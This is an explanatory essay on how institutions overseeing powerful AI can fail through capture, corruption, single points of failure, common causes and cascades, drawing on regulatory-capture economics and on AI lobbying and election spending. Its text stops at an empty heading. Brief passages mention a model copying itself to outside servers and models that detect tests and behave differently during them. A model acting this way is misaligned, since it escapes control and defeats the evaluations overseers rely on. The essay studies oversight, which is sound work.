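# Single points of failure and capture in the institutions that oversee powerful AI, and the safeguards proposed against them

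## Who oversees powerful AI, and how can an overseer fail?

AI oversight means checking the most capable AI systems and the handful of companies that build and run them (the developers), and reporting or acting on the results. These systems are large models that write software, answer scientific questions and, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little human help. An overseer is any person, body or automated system whose job is to check a developer or one of its AI systems.

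An overseer can wrongly approve a dangerous system or wrongly block a safe one. Wrongful approvals get most of the attention because a dangerous system can do irreversible harm. Wrongful blocks can also do harm. They can leave a hospital without a tool that would have caught tumours, and after a few arbitrary refusals, a developer has reason to show its overseers less.

### The overseers in late 2026

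The developer's own board of directors is the overseer closest to the system. Directors, often through a safety committee, can delay or refuse a release, but they depend on management to tell them what the tests found. Official guidance leaves the first decision to the company. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. Under these practices, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a developer should start or resume a training run only after a structured risk assessment and only once its leadership is satisfied.

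Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to deceive. Most work from outside the company, but embedded evaluators work inside it, with access meant to resemble an employee's. The developer usually chooses its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, stating that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select.

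Governments have their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute examines leading models before release, by agreement with developers, but has no legal power to block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación, the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports.

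Unlike the institutes, regulators can compel developers to comply. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and its powers include recalling a model. In the United States, the states have acted first. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Courts get involved only after someone sues over harm or appeals a decision made with the help of an AI system.

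Automated overseers are AI systems that monitor, grade or investigate other AI systems. Agents can produce more text and code in a day than any staff could read, so developers use one model to flag another's suspicious output and pass a small share of it to people.

The newest body, the federal Super Intelligence Force, is hard to classify. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews's *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that its charter is to review AI risks and the channels through which the government learns of breaches and hacks,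 and to recommend a stronger federal response under existing authorities. Clayton said the Force has 120 days to report, which puts the deadline around the end of January 2027. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

So far the Force is a reviewing and coordinating body, and nothing in its charter, as reported, lets it halt a system. Trump has said it should both protect Americans and keep the country ahead. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) quotes Clayton as warning that "the risk of not being first is high". The week before, technology executives at the White House had signed a commitment to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". A parallel Justice Department task force, made public on 5 November, coordinates AI cases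 across the department and acts as its contact with the Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a mandate that focuses mostly on foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI, and much less on whether a developer's own models are safe.

### Five ways to fail

Corruption and capture concern whose interest the overseer serves.

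Corruption is the trade of an overseer's judgement for a private benefit, in breach of duty. *Example: a tester cuts a finding about nerve agents from her report because the developer has promised her a job.*

Capture is broader. An overseer comes to serve the interests of the party it oversees, or of another narrow interest, instead of the public's, and nobody need commit a crime. *Example: an agency whose staff all trained at two developers, and expect to return there, slowly comes to treat every delayed release as a mistake.*

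The other failures lie in how an arrangement of overseers fits together, and honest people can suffer all of them.

A single point of failure is one person, body, supplier or system whose failure alone defeats the whole arrangement. *Example: only one engineer holds the credentials to shut a model down, and she is on a plane the night it starts copying itself to outside servers.*

In a common-cause failure several safeguards fail together because one fault lies behind them all. *Example: a developer's misuse filter, its agent monitor and an outside evaluator's grading tool all run on the same underlying model, and the same odd phrasing blinds all of them.*

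In a cascade, one overseer's failure causes others to fail, usually because they relied on its result. *Example: an evaluator clears a model by mistake, the regulator skips its own tests because of the clearance, and the board approves the release because the regulator raised no objection.*

Common-cause failures and cascades look alike afterwards, since in both cases every check passed and the system was still dangerous, but they need different fixes. A cascade stops at the first overseer who redoes the work instead of trusting the previous result. Redoing the work does not help against a common cause if the second overseer uses the same faulty tool. The two groups of failure also combine, because anyone who wants to corrupt or capture oversight will look first for the single point of failure, where influencing the result is easiest.

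### Incapacity looks the same from outside

An overseer that has not been captured will also miss dangerous systems, publish little and defer to the developer if it has too few people or too little access. The remedy is more money, staff or access, which would make a captured overseer larger without making it independent.

CAISI shows how hard it can be to tell whether an overseer lacks resources or has been captured. In August 2026 Congress started asking why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports public. A body with $10 million, no permanent head and departing staff might well have nothing ready to publish. But two former officials told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings could now be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others see the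 move as a route to more prominence and perhaps more funding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Knowing whether anyone is holding back finished reports would go a long way towards settling the matter. A House committee had already advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). More money would not by itself change whom the centre answers to.

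The pattern of errors can help distinguish an unskilled overseer from a captured one. An overseer that merely lacks skill should err in both directions, with some wrongful approvals and some wrongful blocks, while a captured one errs towards the interest it serves. This test is less reliable where a system goes ahead unless somebody objects, because an overseer too exhausted to object will also err towards approval.

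An overseer can't assess a system it has no access to, but law can often fix this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method because it was a trade secret. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor in a sentence. Untrained volunteers predict reoffending almost as well as COMPAS does, and any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access, so forced disclosure would have fixed most of the problem.

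Rost argues that disclosure is less useful for overseeing the most capable models. Oversight depends on being able to evaluate a model, but recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so even full access to a model's internals and training records does not show how it will act elsewhere. If that is right, overseers will remain partly unable to evaluate such models however much funding they have. The evidence for a general pattern is thin, though. Rost compared six arrangements, from sentencing tools to developers' voluntary commitments, and gave all the ratings himself. The arrangements for the most capable models in his sample are also among the weakest in design, and he says he cannot separate the effect of capable systems from that of immature institutions.

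### What 272 experts said about governance failure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify failing oversight. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three. One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", which 155 of the experts said they had the expertise to rate. The definition they saw covers incapacity, meaning regulation and oversight that are inadequate and "fail to keep pace with AI development", but doesn't mention corruption or capture.

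For each risk the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, looking five years ahead. They did so twice, once for a world in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections ("business as usual") and once for a world in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The scale covered ten areas of harm. This is its wording for three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
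|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to small direct financial loss (<$10,000) | No impact to minor violations in democratic processes (e.g., slight irregularities, limited misinformation) |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life | Moderate to large direct financial loss ($10,000-$1M) | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | Small-scale casualties (1-99) | Major to severe direct financial loss ($1M-$100M) | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions |
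| 4 Severe | Mass casualties to large-scale loss of life (up to 1 million) | Extreme direct financial loss to catastrophic loss ($100M-$10B) | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | >1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity | Economic collapse to global economic collapse ($100B-10T+) | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for catastrophic harm from two risks, governance failure and "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing each other). The figure for competitive dynamics is 16.6%, which implies about 14% for governance failure. With pragmatic efforts, the figure for governance failure is between 5% and 10%. It is not among the five risks listed as most severe.

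These figures are averages of experts' beliefs about how much harm weak governance will do, not about how likely governance is to fail. Individual answers varied widely. One expert gave catastrophe a 40% chance, reasoning that governance failure directly causes other harms such as racing and unsafe deployment. The averages may be too high, because the panel consisted of AI risk specialists, many of them volunteers, who rated only their own fields, and earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. The financial scale also skips from $10 billion to $100 billion, and the study deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have had different policies in mind when they lowered their estimates. The lower estimates under mitigation suggest a shared belief that ordinary measures would help, but give little indication of which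 ones.

For most risks, the experts assigned the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and the public bodies that govern them. Competition pushes developers to cut precautions and gives them a reason to press those bodies for weaker rules. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the two groups are "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another". This is their own interpretation, since they did not put the question to the panel. Such a weakening would be a common-cause failure, as described above, with competition as the cause.

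### Three families of safeguard

Divided authority, which some writers call distributed governance, splits oversight among several bodies so that no one of them decides alone. It addresses the single point of failure and makes capture harder, because a developer has to win over several bodies instead of one. Saeri and colleagues describe the standing objection, an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is shared among so many that no one is held responsible. Dividing authority also does little to fix incapacity. If only a few dozen people can test a frontier model properly, five agencies competing to hire them may each end up with too few.

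In an independent audit, a party with no stake in the result checks a developer's claims and practices. The audit is meant to prevent corruption and capture, and its effectiveness depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays and what the auditor may see. The US agencies' October practices recommend using independent external auditors, but developers are free to ignore the recommendation.

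Override authority is the power to halt, withdraw or forbid a system against the developer's wishes. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over medical devices that contain AI, and had authorised more than 1,250 of them by early 2025. It can order recalls and withdraw authorisations, which is partly why Rost rates its accountability as strong. Most of these devices are narrow programs whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess, and three-quarters of them are for radiology. An overseer with the same power over a general-purpose model would have to use it on weaker evidence, which would raise the risk of both wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks. Developers would also have more to gain from capturing it than from capturing a body that can only publish reports.

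## How does an overseer come to serve the party it oversees?

Most of the theory of capture comes from economists and political scientists who studied how government agencies oversaw airlines, railways and power companies. Much of their reasoning also applies to company boards and outside evaluators, which stand between a firm with something to hide and a public that can't check for itself.

### Concentrated gains, dispersed costs

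The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have come to identify the article with the idea.

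One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices but was worth only as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash. Spread over some 200 million people, the $5 billion came to about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study oil policy or campaign on it to save $25, but the refiners stood to gain enough to do both.

American oil producers preferred import quotas to cash because new firms would have claimed a share of any subsidy. For the same reason, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to ask the state to keep newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938.

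Elections only partly correct this. People vote rarely and on every policy at once, so a small loss on one policy seldom changes how they vote. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund a rival, and they have the money to do it. The many voters who each gained a few dollars from the refusal will not keep the representative in office.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks competed less with the railways. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks. Together, the factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel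 trucks. In his other test, he examined when states began to license barbers, vets and other occupations. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that these results were "not robust".

That evidence is weak support for George Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". A fifty-year assessment in the magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his article. Later economists, starting with Sam Peltzman in 1976, described officials who weigh several interests and sometimes decide against business.

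The imbalance between an organised few and an unorganised many has held up better as an explanation, and it fits AI closely. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape any AI-specific rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law on fraud, injury and contract, which courts apply case by case. That avoids one target for capture, but courts mostly act after the harm, so they are poorly suited to harms that no payment can put right.

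### What an honest report has to pay

Stigler's theory explains why an industry will try to influence its overseer. It gives no way to work out how much it would take to keep the overseer honest. Jean Tirole supplied one in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986), using a model with three levels: a principal who wants the truth, a supervisor who may find it, and an agent who gains if it stays hidden. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to regulation, with Congress as the principal, an agency as the supervisor and a monopoly as the agent. It works like this:

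1. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and Congress does not. A low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the difference as profit.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it.
3. The agency either shows Congress the proof or reports that it found nothing. Congress cannot tell an agency that found nothing from one that is hiding something.
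4. Before the report, the firm can offer the agency something for its silence. The firm will spend up to D, the amount it gains if the proof stays hidden.
5. Only a share of that spending, k, reaches the agency as something it values.

The firm's best offer is therefore worth kD to the agency. To keep the agency honest, Congress must pay it at least kD more for producing proof than for reporting nothing.

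The share k is below one because buying influence is inefficient. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, an official would rather have cash than dinners of the same price, and many officials dislike betraying their public duty. Laffont and Tirole write the cost of delivering $1 of value to the official as $(1 + λ), where λ covers these losses, so k = 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose a tester finds that a developer's new model helps novices grow dangerous viruses, and the developer gains $500 million if nobody hears about it. If k is 1%, the developer has to spend $100 to give the tester a benefit she values at $1. It could therefore use the $500 million to offer her a benefit she values at $5 million, so the reward for an honest report has to be worth at least that much to her. If a rule that stops testers from taking jobs with developers for some years after they leave lowers k to 0.2%, the reward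 she needs falls to $1 million.

| Developer's gain from silence (D) | Share that reaches the tester (k) | Reward an honest report needs (kD) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1% | $5 million |
| $500 million | 0.2% | $1 million |
| $100 million | 1% | $1 million |
| $5 billion | 1% | $50 million |

The reward is owed only when the tester produces such evidence. If one test in twenty produces it, a $5 million reward costs an average of $250,000 per test.

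Almost no overseers are paid extra for honest reports. Stigler wanted to reward regulators on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry, and a flat salary meets that condition. In Tirole's model, however, a flat salary works only if the firm can't get anything of value to the supervisor. Otherwise the supervisor can gain by staying silent, since honesty earns nothing extra. Real officials on flat salaries do report awkward facts, which suggests that conscience and professional pride make the firm's offers worth very little to many of them, but an arrangement that relies on these motives will fail when an official lacks them.

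The table also shows that making less money depend on any one report is cheaper than offering a large reward. Laffont and Tirole reach this conclusion formally. In their model, Congress moves closer to simply reimbursing the firm's costs, which leaves a low-cost firm less profit to hide but also gives the firm less reason to be efficient. No bribe is paid in their solution, but the public still loses because it lives with clumsier rules whose only purpose is to prevent bribes. The AI equivalent might be a staged release, in which a bad finding delays one capability for a month instead of stopping a whole launch. Splitting the supervisor's job between several bodies also makes silence more expensive to buy.

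The assumption that nobody can forge proof matters a lot for AI, because experts can argue at length over whether a model gave "meaningful" help to a would-be poisoner. A $5 million reward for alarming findings would tempt testers to produce them, which would lead to more wrongful blocks.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a group's willingness to pay doesn't determine whether it has influence. In their model, groups exert influence by getting the agency to withhold information from Congress, which is no use to a group that benefits from the truth. Consumers who want high output and low prices therefore have no influence, however well they organise. Residents harmed by the firm's pollution do, because Congress settles for lower output, and so less pollution, when it is badly informed. Oddly, better-organised residents then increase the firm's profit. Congress raises the output it settles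 for when uninformed, to give residents less reason to want silence, and this lets a low-cost firm gain more by hiding its costs. The result depends heavily on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. If Congress can do so, they add, better-organised residents may well hurt the firm.

### Capture without a bribe

Outright bribes are uncommon, as Laffont and Tirole acknowledged. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) shows how a regulator can end up serving a firm without either doing the other a favour. In the paper's model, the regulator can produce a good estimate of the firm's costs at some expense, while the firm offers a less accurate one for free. The government receives a report but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator the same either way. The regulator passes on the firm's estimate to save the expense, and the firm keeps more profit because the government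 knows less. The firm offers its estimate only because the regulator could otherwise produce a better one.

An overseer can come to serve an industry when the industry has a draft of the rules ready first, as happened with electricity regulation in Sweden and at European level. Agrell and Gautier think this kind of capture is quite common in technical sectors. The Swedish government asked its energy regulator, which oversees 180 electricity distributors serving five million households, to regulate quality of service. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme of refunds for power cuts that the distributors' trade association had drawn up. When parliament pressed again for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the scheme's structure and amounts. At European level, the grid operators' association began work on a common technical code for electricity grids in July 2009,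 about twenty months before the planned start of the agency formally responsible for it. An AI institute would be in much the same position if it repackaged a developer's own test results because it lacked the staff to run its own tests.

Companies can also capture an agency by giving it so much technical material that only they have the resources to follow the argument. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010.

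Paying the regulator for accuracy would help, but the government would need some way to measure accuracy, and Agrell and Gautier concede that the government may prefer to tolerate soft capture. A rival source of information is another possible check. They cite a 1992 model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which two interest groups compete to inform a politician, who can audit their claims at a cost, and the rivalry may restrain distortion. This works less well if one side is a company with its own laboratory and the other is a charity that can't do comparable research.

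Overseers can also adopt the views of people they deal with if they identify with them, look up to them or know them socially. James Kwak, writing about financial regulators in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), called this cultural capture. Officials have many chances to form such ties. Laffont and Tirole mention 820 joint committees of officials and company representatives in the American defence sector in 1979, most of which met behind closed doors. They add that an industry can reward an agency by not criticising it in public, because agencies prefer to avoid trouble.

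Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from persuasion. A tester who has worked alongside model builders for years may share their view that some risk is small, and her report would read the same whether she agrees because she admires them or because they showed her that the risk is small.

The most common complaint is that overseers go easy on firms they hope to work for later. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, described this pressure on officers who manage military contracts and expect to need a second career. An officer who takes "too strong a hand in controlling contractor activity" may hurt his job prospects, and he can work this out without being offered a job. The New York Bar also thought the greatest danger arises while officials are still in government and can go easy on firms, rather than after they leave.

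The evidence for this "revolving door" is weaker than the complaints suggest. Agrell and Gautier, citing studies from 1983 and 1992, say that junior and mid-level regulators often sympathise with the firms they oversee and apply the rules softly, but only a small fraction seek or get jobs in the industry. That pattern fits cultural capture better than the hope of a job. The 1992 study, by Makkai and Braithwaite, found that workload also contributes to soft enforcement, because detecting more violations means more work for the regulator. These findings don't rule out the revolving door, because the studies are old, Agrell and Gautier were promoting a rival theory, and the hope of a job can influence many more people than ever get one.

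The revolving door may even improve oversight. Developers hire people who understand their systems, so a tester who wants such a job has a reason to become very good at finding faults and to show that skill openly. Whether the revolving door helps or harms oversight overall probably depends on whether developers hire testers for their skill or their goodwill.

Job bans have drawbacks. Laffont and Tirole note that expertise in regulated industries is scarce, so a ban shrinks the pool of people willing to work for the overseer. Bans are also hard to enforce. They quote a 1982 judgement that conflict-of-interest laws were "virtually impossible to enforce" except in flagrant cases. Congress had restricted contacts between former senior officials and their old agencies four years earlier. The drop from 1% to 0.2% in the invented example assumes that the rule works.

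### Capture by politicians

In the three-level model, Congress wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole call this "clearly an oversimplification", because interest groups also put pressure on legislators. An industry can give to campaigns and mobilise employees, shareholders and suppliers in the right districts. The politicians it wins over can then pressure the agency, since Congress can cut an agency's budget, change its jurisdiction, subject it to embarrassing investigations or abolish it. An honest agency offers little protection against this, because the politicians it reports to may not want the truth.

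Politicians can also capture an overseer. Stigler reasoned that a political party with a monopoly on government could collect most of the benefits of regulation. It would invite industries to ask for protection and then charge them more for it. The threat of losing to another party ordinarily keeps the price down, so on this account fair elections protect regulators in a way that internal ethics rules cannot.

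Political capture can bias test results in either direction. A government that wants to win a race for AI might press its testers to play down a finding, and one that has quarrelled with a particular developer might press them to exaggerate it. Dickinson lists both biased enforcement and capture among the hidden drawbacks of writing new law for each technology. In 1988 Laffont and Tirole cited research holding that American presidents had little actual control over the bureaucracy. That seems doubtful for AI testing if, as former officials of the federal testing centre say, the centre now reports informally to a White House office.

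Shielding an agency from politicians brings back the problem of industry capture, because the legislators who might bully an honest agency are also best placed to discipline one that the industry has won over.

### Alleged often, proved seldom

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people use the word "capture" too freely. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports their view that most claims of capture come with no serious attempt to show causation. They add that the older and more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them. Abolishing regulators looks sensible if industry eventually captures all of them, but it makes more sense to repair them if capture is partial and preventable, as Carpenter and Moss argue.

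On their definition, capture means that regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser therefore has to establish three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for someone to dispute it;
- that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
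- that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, and that its action plausibly caused the shift.

For the first, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. A weakly captured agency may favor the industry and still leave the public better off than it would be with no agency.

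Evidence that a rule benefits large firms does not meet this standard. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises Peltzman's examples, which include the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the American banking reforms of 2010. Both had public purposes and imposed costs that large firms could bear much more easily than small ones. Compulsory safety testing for AI models would probably have the same side effect. A developer that supports it may want to protect the public, burden its smaller rivals, or both.

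The case of OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, shows how hard the test is to meet. Agrell and Gautier present OSHA as an extreme case of soft capture because it has relied on standards written by trade associations. In 1974 it accepted an estimate from industry consultants that a rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastics, would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. An inflated estimate suits an industry that wants a weaker rule, but companies still had to spend money to comply with this one, so an accuser would need to show that an honest estimate would have produced a stricter rule.

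OSHA was also short of staff. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it regulated grew from 58 million to 115 million while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100, so the number of workers per OSHA employee rose from about 25,000 to about 55,000. An agency that understaffed will borrow standards wherever it can find them. If business lobbying caused the shortage, the shortage is itself evidence of capture, but otherwise OSHA may have lacked only capacity.

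The standard requires intent and action from the industry, so it leaves out a politician who steers an agency for electoral reasons, and it is hard to apply to officials who came to share the industry's outlook without anyone planning it. Using statutes to define the public interest is a deeper problem, because Stigler argued that industries obtain statutes that serve them. This method is also hard to apply where little law exists. The federal AI testing centre, for instance, still has no statutory mandate to depart from.

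Proof of intent is usually found in private messages and conversations that come out years later, if at all. It makes sense to require such proof before accusing an agency of capture, but not before guarding against it. A rule on which jobs testers can take, or a smaller stake in each test result, is worth having even if nobody has yet tried to influence them.

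## How far has industry captured AI policy?

AI companies spend heavily to influence policy, and researchers have documented many of the ways they do it. It is much less clear whether this has turned policy away from the public interest. The main studies rely on counts of attempts at influence or on experts' accounts of them, and none measures whether a rule changed as a result.

### Seventeen experts and a hundred news articles

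Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said industry shapes policy through agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials take up). Thirteen named advocacy, ten named academic capture (influence over research and researchers), and nine named information management (control over what officials learn). Seven named officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven named influence over the media. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

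This study recorded experts' perceptions. Its numbers show how many experts raised each channel, but not how often companies use it or whether it works. The interviews took place before most of the lobbying and election spending described below.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, counted reported cases instead. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles from two sources:

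- They drew 25 at random from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum.
- They took the other 75 from Reuters. A Google News search on AI policy, covering periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, returned 24,629 results. Keeping only Reuters stories with relevant words in the title left 683, and a manual check of the titles left 181. The team sampled 75 of these across the periods.

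Two researchers coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common in 35. Even careful people using a codebook evidently disagree about what counts as capture.

The final count was 249 instances. The largest category was influence over public debate and knowledge, followed by evasion of the law. Some articles described companies disregarding existing laws (17%) or stretching their meaning (14%). Almost half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16%) or that it is red tape (15%).

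How common a mechanism appears depends heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the researchers had built the forum collection from articles about capture. News outlets also cover lawsuits and public statements more than private meetings. Some categories are very broad. "Playing victim", for instance, includes a company publicly complaining that rules are unfair. A company that breaks privacy law has evaded its regulator, which is different from capturing it, and a regulator that then sues is doing its job.

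Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show any effect on regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their count can support.

### What companies tell regulators

Companies may also use the language of safety to weaken oversight, as Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that technical statements about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. The White House accord of September 2026, in which developers promised to police themselves, fits their argument, although the administration may have wanted only a voluntary promise anyway.

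Tran and colleagues looked for a different kind of influence, the "information capture" described in the previous section. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The team collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short and duplicate submissions, they used language models to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

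Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from most other groups. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society organisations and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites even though the industry calls for "evidence-based" policy. Businesses seldom cited their own research, but when they did, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

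But citations are a rough measure of information. A company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and the "website" category may include detailed technical reports. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, so some of the industry's better-documented arguments may reach regulators through them. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to one.

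Earlier research on public comments is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they made no change to the binding text. Public comments are also the most visible way to lobby an agency, so a company would probably make an awkward request in a meeting instead.

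### Lobbying

Lobbying by the newer developers has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million. Meta still spent far more, at $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

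The totals are approximate. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three figures above add up to only $5.8 million, a gap that Infobae attributes to different accounting methods.

Companies paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent roughly $18 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to POGO, while the federal AI testing centre has $10 million for the whole year.

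These figures measure lobbying effort. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that a company got what it wanted, and that a topic listed in a filing doesn't show which side the company took.

### Election money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterms. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of the races were called.

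| Network | Backers include | Wants | Spent | Backed candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

The table shows that some of the money is on the side of AI regulation, although an advocate of regulation told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife also gave a combined $166 million, mostly to Republicans.

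The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. The analysis also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

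The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the primary in June. In South Carolina, committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator, who then lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The candidates who wrote Colorado's and California's AI laws both won seats in Congress.

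Money can influence lawmakers without winning elections. A state legislator considering an AI bill knows that sponsoring it may draw an $8 million opposition campaign, and may drop the idea. This influence does not appear in election results or disclosure filings.

### People who change sides

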